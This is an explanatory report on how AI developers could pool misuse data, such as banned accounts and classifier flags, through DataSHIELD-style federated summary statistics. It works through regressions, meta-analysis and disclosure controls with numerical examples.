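# What DataSHIELD-Style Summary Statistics Protect When AI Developers Pool Misuse Data

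## Misuse data, existing exchanges and the parties to a pool

Federated analysis computes statistics over records held by several organisations without gathering the records in one place. An analyst sends a query to each organisation (a data holder), which runs it on its own machines and returns only the results. Health researchers have long worked this way, many of them with an open-source system called DataSHIELD.

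Companies that develop AI systems have a similar problem. People use chatbots and coding agents to write malware, run scams and spread propaganda. Each developer sees only what happens on its own service, and its logs are too private and too commercially sensitive to give to a rival. Developers could instead pool summary statistics (numbers computed from many records, such as counts, means or the coefficients of a model). How much protection this gives depends on what the records contain, who receives the numbers and what the recipient wants to find out.

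### What a developer holds

Misuse data begins as raw logs, the stored text and metadata of users' exchanges with a system. Developers run programs called classifiers over these logs to flag prompts or conversations that probably break the rules. A flag is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. The company's investigators therefore give more weight to patterns of behaviour than to single exchanges.

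Some flags and investigations end in a ban. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 and 11.4 million in the following six months (Anthropic, 2026). The later total also includes bans for breaching the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so it does not show that misuse rose nearly eightfold. Some bans are also mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans.

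Investigated cases are far fewer but much more detailed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic wrote a summary of what each user had done. The researchers extracted the techniques described in each summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations across 482 techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They chose accounts they knew enough about to map, so the 832 are not a random sample of banned accounts.

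A case file can also hold evidence from outside the log. In one of OpenAI's cases, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that, according to other reports, had also been used to send phishing messages. Details like this make a case useful to an investigator and easy to tie to a person.

Incident reports describe events, and many come from outside the developer. The public AI Incident Database had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review submissions. McGregor separates misuse, where someone intends the harm, from accidents, where no one does, and from security incidents, where the AI system is the target. These categories can overlap, and McGregor also counts misuse as a security incident if a hosted model answers a request that its guardrails should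 have stopped.

A record is one row of data about one unit, which may be a conversation, an account, a network of accounts or an event, depending on the kind of misuse data. Counts of one unit don't convert neatly into counts of another. OpenAI traced several ChatGPT accounts to what it judged to be a single Russian-speaking malware developer, so Anthropic's 832 accounts may not represent 832 people. Developers would have to agree on a unit before adding up their figures.

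### Questions one company cannot answer alone

Take a rare kind of misuse. Of the 832 accounts, 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means working from one compromised machine to others in the same network, and fewer than 12 used it for remote-access services. Counts this small bounce around by chance. If cases arrive independently, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so a developer with 12 cases in a year has an uncertainty of about 3.5, or 29%. Six developers with 12 cases each would have 72 between them, with an uncertainty of about 8.5, or 12%. (The six equal counts are invented for the illustration, and the sum assumes that no offender appears in two companies' data.)

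Developers would also have to pool some measure of total use, along with the cases, to work out how common a rare misuse is across the industry. McGregor compares this to cars, where the useful figure is harm per mile travelled. Companies may guard data on total use more closely than data on their bans.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. It is hard to tell how much from one company's data, because the same company runs the detectors and counts what they find. If other developers using different classifiers saw a similar rise, a change in Anthropic's detection would be a less likely explanation.

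Other questions concern associations, such as which techniques go with high risk scores. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all 832 accounts, and no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts as well. A regression fitted to several companies' records at once could test whether this holds for users of other models, provided that the companies score accounts alike. At present they share little of a common scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed one for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it rates them by the capability gained, the scope and the ease of deployment. The proposal does not cover accounts or incidents, but pooling requires this sort of agreement.

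Summary statistics do little to show whether two companies have dealt with the same offender. Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI then linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI credits Anthropic's detailed public report for the connection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Finding such links requires names, addresses and other identifying details, which counts leave out.

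### What developers exchange now

The main channel between leading developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up information sharing. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning;
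- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, with examples such as potential threat actors and cyber-threat indicators;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or offensive hacking.

The agreement is deliberately limited to major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber threats. Many of the scams and influence operations in OpenAI's reports would probably fall outside its scope.

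The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, records that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The report gives no figures for how much members had shared.

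The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) is more conceptual. It names the six companies in the first phase (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and aims at prevention. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

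By these definitions, a statistical pool would be information sharing. The Forum argues that near misses and other early signals too minor for a formal report should be shared through voluntary channels. Statistics are best suited to such small, numerous events. The Forum warns that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear a competitive disadvantage, a regulatory penalty or legal liability. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, and the Forum designed the arrangement with antitrust law in mind.

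A second exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft on 4 August 2026, a week after the alliance was formed. It then had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme, as the precedent. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would notify those affected, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and publish guidance, in some cases with reusable tests and detection rules.

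According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft sets deadlines of four business days for telling the exchange about an incident and 30 days for publishing a preliminary report. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the first version. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest holders of misuse data, were not members of the alliance. SAFE's emphasis also differs from the Forum's. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) presents SAFE mainly as a response to mishaps with autonomous agents, where the user may have done nothing wrong.

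Going by their public descriptions, both exchanges carry reports and artifacts, such as a jailbreak or a detection rule, but not federated statistics. SAFE would analyse incidents across companies, but members would first have to hand over the details, which federated analysis is meant to avoid.

There also seems to be no published pilot in which AI developers pool misuse data through federated statistics. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none, but one search is weak evidence, and companies could run a trial without announcing it. The search did find work in neighbouring fields. *Federated Cyber Defense* (2025) reports on a ransomware detector trained across separate servers, which did about as well as one trained on all the data in one place. The paper is aimed at security vendors, whose contracts often forbid them to move logs off customers' devices. It concludes that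 customer information stays "fully protected" because it stays local, but keeping data local and protecting the information in it are separate claims that each need proof.

*Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) is closer to what AI developers would need. It combines summary statistics from different manufacturers' data on complications with devices that remove blood clots. Without added privacy noise, the federated model scored slightly better than a model fitted to one merged dataset (3.19 against 2.93, where higher is better). The paper explains that merging the data assumes one pattern of complications for all devices, when the patterns differ by manufacturer. AI developers also have different products and users, so they might well find the same. However, the paper's privacy guarantee covers single adverse events and not a manufacturer's overall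 record, which is what a competitor would most like to see.

### DataSHIELD

The DataSHIELD project began in 2009 and is used mainly in health and biomedical research, where a single study often has too few patients and the law or the patients' consent restricts copying records. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *DataSHIELD*, describe the basic rule that the analysis goes to the data and individual records do not move. Each data holder keeps its records on a server behind its own firewall. The analyst's computer sends commands to all the servers, and each one returns summary statistics after automatic checks for results that would reveal too much. An earlier paper, *Data harmonization and federated analysis of population-based studies*, described these outputs as data that "cannot possibly lead to the identification" of individuals. Avraam and colleagues make a weaker claim, that protective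 methods reduce the likelihood of disclosure "rather than attempting to guarantee that it cannot" happen. Disclosure here means that someone learns from released results what was meant to stay hidden about a person, a record or a company.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

"Protected" can refer to four different things in a pool of misuse data.

- The content of a record: what a user typed, the code the model wrote, or the values in one row of a table.
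- A person's presence in the data. To appear among accounts banned for malware is damaging whatever the row contains, and the 1,700 overturned bans show that some of the people there did nothing to deserve it.
- A fact about a person, which can come out even if nobody recovers a row. Suppose a table shows that every pooled account from one small laboratory carries a flag for questions about pathogens. Anyone who knows that a certain researcher there has an account in the pool now knows about the flag.
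- A company's own figures, such as its number of users, its bans by type of misuse or the share of attacks that its safeguards miss. A statistic can hide every individual perfectly and still give these away.

Four parties might try to learn them. An outside reader sees only what the pool publishes, but outside readers include the offenders. OpenAI describes a scam network that removed the em dashes from its model-written text, apparently because public discussion had identified them as a sign of AI writing. An authorised analyst can do more, by choosing the queries and comparing the answers. A participating competitor knows its own contribution, so in a pool of two companies it can subtract its own count from the total to get the other's.

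The coordinator, which collects and combines the data holders' answers, may see each company's figures even when the published result is a single sum. In DataSHIELD, the analyst's own computer combines the answers and can show each site's results beside the pooled ones. This is useful for comparing groups of patients but a drawback when the data holders are rivals. The roles can overlap in other ways. A developer whose staff serve as analysts has a competitor's motives and can choose the queries, and a coordinator could pass what it sees to one of the participants. The thrombectomy paper excludes this last case by assuming that the server follows the protocol and colludes with nobody, though it may try to infer private information from what it receives.

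## Estimating from summary statistics without moving records

A developer can contribute to a joint estimate without sharing its logs, as long as the numbers it sends contain all the information the estimate requires from those logs. For many common statistics, a few sums are enough.

### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is sufficient for an unknown quantity when the rest of the data gives no further information about that quantity. More exactly, given the value of the statistic, the probability of any particular dataset does not depend on the unknown quantity. Suppose a classifier flags each of *n* accounts independently, with the same probability *p*. Any particular list with *k* flagged accounts then has probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This probability is the same whichever *k* accounts were flagged, so anyone estimating *p* can discard the list and keep only *n* and *k*.

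Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the model. If one offender opened forty of the flagged accounts, the accounts are not independent and *k* omits important information. Sufficiency also doesn't guarantee privacy, since the complete dataset is itself a sufficient statistic. Federated analysis needs sufficient statistics that are short and can be added across sites.

Counts are the easiest case. In a hypothetical example, three developers, A, B and C, each count the accounts they have flagged for cyber misuse, separating those with tool access (where the model can run code or operate other software) from those without it.

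| Developer | Flagged, with tool access | Flagged, without tool access |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 20,000 | 60 of 80,000 |
| B | 9 of 3,000 | 12 of 12,000 |
| C | 30 of 10,000 | 20 of 40,000 |
| All three | 79 of 33,000 | 92 of 132,000 |

The bottom row is the sum of the others. The odds of a flag are the number of flagged accounts divided by the number of unflagged ones, so they are 79/32,921 with tool access and 92/131,908 without. The odds with tool access are about 3.44 times the odds without. The developers would have got exactly the same odds ratio by merging their account lists.

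A pooled mean has to weight each developer by its number of accounts. The developers' overall flag rates are 0.10%, 0.14% and 0.10%, which average 0.113%, but the true rate is 171 of 165,000 accounts, or 0.104%. The plain average is too high because it gives B's 15,000 accounts as much weight as A's 100,000. Developers can avoid this error by each sending a total and a number of accounts. For a variance, each also sends the sum of the squared values.

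Linear regression works the same way. It predicts a number, such as an account's risk score, as a weighted sum of the account's features. Write **X**ₖ for site *k*'s table of features and **y**ₖ for its column of outcomes. The best-fitting weights for all sites together are

(Σ **X**ₖᵀ**X**ₖ)⁻¹ (Σ **X**ₖᵀ**y**ₖ).

Each site therefore sends a small table containing the product of each pair of features, summed over its records, and a column containing the product of each feature and the outcome, summed the same way. *Multiple imputation for analysis of incomplete data in distributed health data networks* points out that a single message from each site is enough.

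### Logistic regression in rounds

A flag is a yes-or-no outcome, for which the usual model is logistic regression. In the example it has two coefficients:

log odds of a flag = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*,

where *x* is 1 for an account with tool access and 0 for one without. The slope, *b*₁, is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

No formula gives these coefficients in one step for logistic regression in general. The likelihood (the probability of the observed flags, given the coefficients) contains a term for every account, and these terms change with the coefficients in a way that no fixed, short set of sums can capture. So the coordinator has to ask for new sums each time it revises its guess. Jones, Sheehan and colleagues (2012), in *DataSHIELD – shared individual-level analysis without sharing the data*, set out the procedure:

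1. The coordinator sends the current coefficients to every data holder.
2. Each data holder uses them to compute a predicted probability *p* for each of its accounts. It then computes a score vector, whose entries are Σ(*y* − *p*) and Σ(*y* − *p*)*x*, with *y* equal to 1 for a flagged account and 0 otherwise. It also computes an information matrix, whose entries are Σ*p*(1 − *p*), Σ*p*(1 − *p*)*x* (which appears twice) and Σ*p*(1 − *p*)*x*².
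3. The coordinator adds up the score vectors and the information matrices. It multiplies the summed score by the inverse of the summed information and adds the result to the coefficients.
4. The coordinator sends out the new coefficients, and everyone repeats the process until the coefficients barely change.

The score measures how far the predictions miss, and in which direction. The information matrix measures how sharply the likelihood curves around the current estimate, which determines how big a step to take. Each site can compute its own part of both because an account's contribution depends only on its own row and on coefficients that every site has.

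DataSHIELD starts from coefficients of zero by default, according to *Federated Time-to-Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* (Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues, 2026). With coefficients of zero, the model gives every account a 50% chance of being flagged. It predicts 50,000 flags among A's 100,000 accounts, but there are only 100, so the first entry of A's score is 100 − 50,000 = −49,900. Among the 20,000 accounts with tool access, it predicts 10,000 flags, but there are only 40, so the second entry is 40 − 10,000 = −9,960. Each account adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the information.

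| Developer | Score, intercept | Score, tool access | Information, all accounts | Information, tool access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −49,900 | −9,960 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| B | −7,479 | −1,491 | 3,750 | 750 |
| C | −24,950 | −4,970 | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| Sum | −82,329 | −16,421 | 41,250 | 8,250 |

Since *x* is always 0 or 1, *x*² equals *x*, and three of the four entries in the summed matrix are 8,250. To find the first step, the coordinator solves two equations:

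41,250*b*₀ + 8,250*b*₁ = −82,329

8,250*b*₀ + 8,250*b*₁ = −16,421

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 33,000*b*₀ = −65,908, so the new coefficients are about −1.997 for the intercept and 0.007 for the slope.

The fit is still very poor, because the model now predicts that 12% of accounts will have a flag, with or without tool access, when the true figure is around 0.1%. The fit improves over the next rounds, with the slope reaching 0.022 after the second round, 0.39 after the fifth and 1.236 after the ninth, where it settles. The intercept settles at −7.268. Raising *e* to the power 1.236 gives 3.44, the same odds ratio as before. The inverse of the final information matrix gives a standard error of 0.154 for the slope, and so a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 4.6 for the odds ratio.

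The nine rounds are unnecessary with one yes-or-no feature, because the counts in the first table are already sufficient. The procedure becomes useful when the analyst adds features such as account age, country and a risk score from 0 to 100. A table of counts would then need thousands of cells, most of them empty or nearly so, while the score vector and information matrix stay small.

Jones and colleagues require every site to record the outcome and the features in the same format and on the same scale, and each person to appear at only one site. Both conditions are harder for AI developers to meet than for medical studies, because companies define and detect misuse differently and one offender can hold accounts with several of them.

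The analyst must also decide which parameters the sites share. The model above has a single intercept, as if all three developers flagged accounts without tool access at the same underlying rate. This does little harm in the example, because exactly a fifth of each developer's accounts have tool access. If one company had both more flags and more tool users than the others, the slope would include some of the difference between companies. The usual remedy is a separate intercept for each site. DataSHIELD can fit these, but Svennblad and colleagues explain that it rejects a categorical variable that never varies within a site, so the analyst has to code each site as a 0-or-1 variable.

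### Combining models that each site has fitted

A simpler way to pool is for each developer to fit the model to its own data and send the resulting slope and standard error once. The coordinator then combines the slopes in an inverse-variance meta-analysis, an average that weights each slope by one divided by its squared standard error so that precise estimates count for more. Burke, Ensor and Riley (2016), in *Meta-analysis using individual participant data*, call this whole procedure the two-stage approach, and call fitting one model to everyone's records the one-stage approach.

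| Developer | Odds ratio | Slope | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.67 | 0.982 | 0.204 | 58% |
| B | 3.01 | 1.101 | 0.441 | 12% |
| C | 6.02 | 1.794 | 0.289 | 29% |

The weighted average is 1.234, which gives an odds ratio of 3.43, against 3.44 from the joint fit. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023), in *Two-stage or not two-stage?*, reviewed comparisons of the two approaches and found that they give very similar results unless most studies have few participants or events. When the approaches disagree on larger studies, the cause is usually that the researchers made different assumptions in the two analyses.

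One of their cases is a set of 25 trials of vitamin D against respiratory infections, with 10,933 participants. The one-stage odds ratio was 0.88 and the two-stage odds ratio was 0.80 because the researchers had used different methods to estimate how much the true effect varied between trials. The two-stage odds ratio was also 0.88 when that variation was set to zero in both analyses.

The three developers' results show the same sensitivity. The average above assumes that tool access has the same true effect at every developer, although C's odds ratio is more than twice A's. A common alternative, the DerSimonian–Laird method, lets the effect vary between developers and weights them more equally. It gives an odds ratio of 3.63, with a much wider interval, from 2.1 to 6.3. Choosing between these two methods affects the result far more here than choosing between a one-stage and a two-stage analysis.

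The methods differ most when events are sparse. A meta-analysis treats each local slope as normally distributed with a known standard error, which is a poor approximation when a site has only a few cases. Riley and colleagues give fewer than ten events in a group as a rough warning sign, and B has nine. If B had instead flagged three accounts with tool access and none without, its local odds ratio would be infinite. The standard correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, which brings B's odds ratio down to 28. Adding 0.1 would have made it 124, so the estimate depends largely on the size of the correction. The joint fit needs no correction because it counts B's three cases together with the other sites' cases.

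When B is pooled with A and C, its problem has little effect on the combined odds ratio, which would be 3.59 from the meta-analysis and 3.66 from the joint fit. The problem becomes serious when most sites are like B. Riley and colleagues describe seven trials with sparse events in which the two-stage odds ratio was 1.31 and the one-stage odds ratio was 1.91. The one-stage estimate uses a more exact likelihood, but its interval ran from 0.36 to 10.15, so joint fitting had not made up for the scarcity of events.

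Jégou, Bachot and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with DataSHIELD in *Capability and accuracy of usual statistical analyses in a real-world setting*. They split a synthetic dataset of 315 breast cancer patients into three parts and compared federated results with those from the whole. For regressions they used DataSHIELD's meta-analysis functions, which gave fairly close results for most models with one explanatory variable. They also fitted a survival model with several variables to 222 patients, 25 of whom had a relapse or died (12, 8 and 5 in the three parts). For patients with the most advanced tumours, the hazard ratio (a ratio of event rates) was 4.72 in the full data but infinite in the meta-analysis. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to variability between the databases. Since the researchers had split one dataset at random, the small numbers in each part seem the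 more likely cause.

Rare misuse is exactly the kind of data that produces such numbers, so a pool of developers has good reason to prefer joint fitting. Jones and colleagues make a different case for it. They expect the two methods to give very similar estimates in general, and see the main advantage as flexibility, because the analyst can try a new question without waiting for every site to prepare a new analysis. Both arguments can hold, the first for rare events and the second for everything else. Joint fitting can also include features of a whole site, such as whether a developer checks its users' identity. A local model cannot estimate the effect of something that never varies locally, as *Decentralized Analysis of Brain Imaging Data* points out. (With three developers, though, such an estimate would rest on only three points of comparison.)

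The analyst does not have to choose a method in advance, because DataSHIELD has functions for both. *A Federated Database for Obesity Research* ran them side by side on 16 cohorts, and Riley and colleagues recommend reporting both where possible.

The methods also differ in what each site sends. In a joint fit with ten coefficients, each site sends ten entries of the score vector and 55 distinct entries of the information matrix in every round. In a meta-analysis, each site sends at most ten estimates with their variances and covariances, and does so only once. The meta-analysis requires less data from each site, but it reveals each developer's own result, such as C's odds ratio of 6.02, to whoever combines the results.

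The larger message can expose more. In the first round of the example, the coordinator can multiply A's information entries by four to get its 100,000 accounts and the 20,000 with tool access. Adding half of each number to the matching score gives 100 flags and 40 flags. The coordinator then has A's whole row of the table, before the fit has produced a useful estimate. If A sends only its slope and standard error, the coordinator cannot work out the four counts from those two numbers. It can if A also sends its intercept and the intercept's standard error. All of this disclosure comes from a single model, without anyone combining many queries to extract records.

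### Tests against pooled data

Avraam and colleagues describe DataSHIELD's analyses as mathematically identical, in most cases, to analysing the merged data. For jointly fitted regressions, this equivalence follows from the algebra, and the tests mainly check that the software implements the algebra correctly.

Jones and colleagues simulated six studies of heart attacks with between 100 and 2,000 people each, 4,600 in all. They fitted a logistic regression on blood pressure, body mass index and a genetic variant, once on the merged data and once by combining summaries from the six studies. The coefficients and standard errors were the same to all three decimal places reported, and both fits took four rounds. (Over a third of the people were cases, so a start at 50% would have been much nearer the truth than in the developers' example.)

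Two years later, Gaye, Marcon and colleagues (2014) tested the method on real data in *DataSHIELD: taking the analysis to the data, not the data to the analysis*. They used four European health studies, with about 107,000 participants in total, that had agreed to let their records be merged as well as analysed remotely. The model included age, sex, three classes of body mass index, an interaction between sex and body mass index, and a separate term for each study. All ten coefficients and their standard errors matched those from the merged analysis to five decimal places. This is better evidence than the simulation because real studies differ in size and baseline risk.

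More recent work extends the method to distributional regression, which models the spread and shape of an outcome as well as its average. A developer might want this for risk scores, where growth in the upper tail could matter more than a shift in the mean. *Federated generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* (Swenne, Intemann and colleagues, 2025) proves that its federated algorithm gives the same answer as the original and tests it on children's health data from Germany and Spain. For blood pressure in 4,065 children, the coefficients differed from those in the merged analysis only at the tenth decimal place or beyond. *dGAMLSS* presents another exact algorithm for the same family of models.

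In a second, harder test, Swenne and colleagues estimated growth curves for the height of 2,064 girls, using flexible curves made of pieces joined at chosen ages. With the joins in the same places, the fitted parameters agreed to the third decimal place. But placing the joins requires the lowest and highest ages in the data, which may belong to identifiable children. When the researchers used blurred versions of these two ages, one of the four parameters differed slightly, although the growth curves looked the same.

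The federated fit took over 1,000 times as long as the ordinary one, mostly because the client and servers exchanged so many messages, in some cases more than 1,000. The researchers simulated separate sites by opening several connections to one server, and they warn that the fit could take even longer if a real data holder had a slow connection. Their software also doesn't give standard errors yet, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether a difference between two groups of accounts is more than chance.

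### Models that do not reduce to small sums

Two sites can add their separate sums to get a joint sum, but they cannot work out their joint median from their separate medians, however large the sites are. Jégou and colleagues found that federated counts, means and standard deviations matched the full data exactly, though many of the counts did so only after the researchers had worked around DataSHIELD's block on small cells. The federated median, a weighted combination of the local medians, was off by more than 5% for 5 of 25 variables.

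Survival analysis models the time until an event, such as the time from when a developer's user opens an account to the account's first flag. The standard method, Cox regression, compares each person who has an event with everyone still at risk at that moment, across all sites. Sites can compute their shares of these comparisons separately only if they know when each event happened, and an exact time can identify a person. According to Svennblad and colleagues, most existing federated versions share the event times.

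They get around this by cutting time into intervals and assuming a constant event rate within each. Each person has one row for every interval in which they were observed. They then fit a Poisson regression, the usual model for counts and rates, which DataSHIELD can already do through the same rounds of scores and information matrices. The federated Poisson model equals the Poisson model on merged data, but it only approximates Cox regression, and the approximation is better with narrower intervals. Intervals that are too narrow contain too few events, which makes the estimates unstable and can violate DataSHIELD's limits on small counts and large models.

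Svennblad and colleagues demonstrate the method on a public lung cancer dataset split into two halves. With 13 intervals, the coefficient for women was −0.502 (standard error 0.167), meaning a death rate about 40% lower than that of men the same age. They give no merged-data or Cox estimate alongside it, so the example shows only that the procedure runs. The case that the method gives the same estimates as merged data rests on the algebra and the earlier regression tests.

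Grouped records are harder still to model. If the same offender runs many accounts, those accounts resemble one another, and a mixed model allows for this by giving each group its own random effect. For continuous outcomes, Luo, Islam and colleagues (2022) show in *DLMM as a lossless one-shot algorithm* how to fit such a model across sites exactly and in one round. For yes-or-no outcomes, the likelihood averages over all possible values of the random effects and does not break down into small sums. *A privacy-preserving and computation-efficient federated algorithm for generalized linear mixed models* therefore replaces the likelihood with an approximation built from each site's derivatives. According to Svennblad and colleagues, DataSHIELD does not currently support random effects.

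The gradient used to train a neural network is a sum over records, but an unusually large one. It has an entry for every parameter in the network, and there may be billions.

Even where the fit is exact, the analyst loses some ways of checking it. Statisticians usually look at residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual values, to find where a model goes wrong. A residual belongs to a single record, so DataSHIELD keeps it on the server and shows the analyst only a histogram or quantiles. An analyst who notices a cluster of badly predicted accounts cannot open them to see what they have in common, and would have to ask the developer's staff to look.

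## The controls in DataSHIELD

DataSHIELD keeps residuals on the server because of a general rule that an analyst may use individual records in a calculation but may not look at them. The software enforces part of this rule, and agreements between people have to cover the rest.

### A query from start to finish

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many accounts developers A, B and C have flagged, with and without tool access. The command for this is `ds.table`. Avraam and colleagues describe the steps that follow, which are the same at each developer:

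1. The analyst's computer sends the command over an encrypted connection to the developer's web service. A firewall blocks traffic that the developer has not permitted.
2. A program called Opal or Armadillo, which sits between the network and the data, checks the analyst's login. It also checks which datasets this person may analyse and which functions they may use.
3. A parser rejects the command unless it calls an approved function and contains only permitted characters. DataSHIELD is built on the statistical language R, but the analyst cannot send ordinary R code, which could print or copy the whole dataset.
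4. The approved function checks that its inputs make sense for the calculation. Some disclosure checks also happen here. A regression function, for example, compares the number of parameters with the number of records before it fits anything.
5. The function computes the table from the individual records.
6. The function checks the finished table and sends it back only if it passes. The analyst's computer then adds up the tables from the three developers.

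The encryption and the login keep out strangers. Everything after that limits people who have permission to be there.

The functions on the server come in two types. An aggregate function, such as the one behind `ds.table`, returns a statistic to the analyst. An assign function stores a new object on the server and returns only status information, such as whether every site created the object. An analyst might use an assign function to convert a column of risk scores from text to numbers, then an aggregate function to get the mean.

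Under this division, data-based results leave the server only through aggregate functions, so reviewers know to look for leaks there. DataSHIELD's developers remove outputs that describe single records from these functions, and they check that error messages don't reveal data by accident. They have also left out any equivalent of R's `print` command. Assign functions still need limits because they determine which records the next statistic describes. An analyst who could store any subset could ask for the mean of a single account.

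### Thresholds and blocked functions

The core package on the server is called dsBase. Avraam and colleagues list its controls as of version 6.3:

| Control | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `nfilter.tab` | 3 | Blocks a table if any non-empty cell has fewer records than this |
| `nfilter.subset` | 3 | Blocks the creation of a subset with fewer records than this |
| `nfilter.glm` | 0.33 | Blocks a regression if its parameters exceed this share of the site's records |
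| `nfilter.levels.max` | 40 | Withholds the list of a variable's categories if there are more than this |
| `nfilter.levels.density` | 0.33 | Withholds the same list if the categories exceed this share of the records |
| `nfilter.string` and `nfilter.stringShort` | 80 and 20 characters | Reject longer text inputs, which could hide code |
| `nfilter.kNN` | 3 | Sets the fewest neighbouring records that a plot may average into one point |
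| `nfilter.noise` | 0.25 | Sets the least random noise that a plot may add, as a share of the variable's variance |
| `datashield.privacyControlLevel` | "banana" | Blocks eight functions that an analyst could use in known inference attacks |

The limits on categories go back to an early mistake. Avraam, Burton and colleagues (2022) recall in *Statement* that when the team first introduced a function for handling categories, anyone who applied it to a continuous variable saw every value on the screen. A column of email addresses in misuse data would pose a similar risk, because nearly every value is unique.

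The limit on regression parameters guards against models so flexible that they reproduce individual outcomes. It gives little protection in a large dataset. It would let Developer B, which has 15,000 accounts, take part in a model with 4,950 parameters, although B has flagged only 21 accounts.

In 2022, researchers showed that an analyst could rebuild records by combining permitted functions. DataSHIELD has several privacy levels that block different functions. The "permissive" level blocks none and used to be the default, according to *Disclosure control*, an archived page of the project's wiki. The "banana" level blocks eight, including those that generate random numbers and those that build sequences of the analyst's choosing. "Avocado" instead blocks 14 functions for selecting, joining and recoding data, and "non-permissive" blocks all of these and one more.

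These lists change as people find problems. In August 2025, *dsBase and dsBaseClient 6.3.4* (Wheater, 2025) announced a further level, "carrot", to address a disclosure issue in the existing levels. It blocks two more functions than "banana", one for repeating values and one for stacking tables. Each organisation updates its own servers, so a pool of developers would have to agree on a version as well as settings.

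The data holder chooses all these values, and the analyst can see them but cannot change them. An administrator sets them in Opal. ISGlobal's *Disclosure filter configurations* shows that a server can have several profiles with different filters, so a developer could give a competitor's analysts a stricter profile than it gives its own staff.

### The price of stricter settings

Avraam and colleagues accept a table threshold of 1 (no limit) for research on rare diseases, where small counts are common. They also regard 5 or 10 as justifiable, since many data custodians use those values. *Disclosure control* notes that many census providers are moving to 10. A network of stroke registries described in *Federating European REgistries for Stroke* (2026) suppresses any output based on fewer than 10 people.

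Misuse data presents the same difficulty as rare-disease data. B's count of nine flagged accounts with tool access would pass a threshold of 3 or 5 but not 10. If B split the nine by country or type of misuse, even a threshold of 3 would probably block the table.

Tomasoni, Lombardo and Lauria (2024), in *Strengths and limitations of non-disclosive data analysis*, exceeded the regression limit when they tried to predict which breast cancer patients would be free of the disease after five years, using five datasets of gene activity. Their preferred model had 25 terms, but DataSHIELD blocked it when they held back one dataset at a time for testing. They removed terms until the model passed the check, which left 17. The 25-term model, fitted to a local copy of the data, performed 4% better on average.

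The smallest dataset probably caused the refusal. It had 57 patients, and 0.33 × 57 is 18.8, just enough for 17 terms and an intercept. Each site checks the number of parameters in the model against its own number of records, so one small site can limit the model for every site. In a pool of AI developers, a start-up with a few dozen investigated cases could limit the models that much larger companies can fit with the pooled data.

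Blocking functions also takes up staff time. According to the release notes in DataSHIELD's *Version 6.2.0*, the data owner has to do more of the work of preparing data for users when those functions are unavailable. The effect is clearest in dsTidyverse, an add-on package for rearranging data. DataSHIELD's documentation shows that analysts can use it to filter, sort and group records at the "permissive" and "banana" levels but not at the two stricter ones. At those stricter levels, an analyst who wanted to study only accounts opened in the past month would have to ask each developer to prepare that subset. Even the default blocks some harmless work. Bodil, a user of the project's forum, wanted some random numbers for a test and found that the server would not generate them.

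### A cell with two accounts

Suppose that B had flagged two accounts with tool access instead of nine. Its table would look like this:

| Developer B | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With tool access | 2 | 2,998 |
| Without tool access | 12 | 11,988 |

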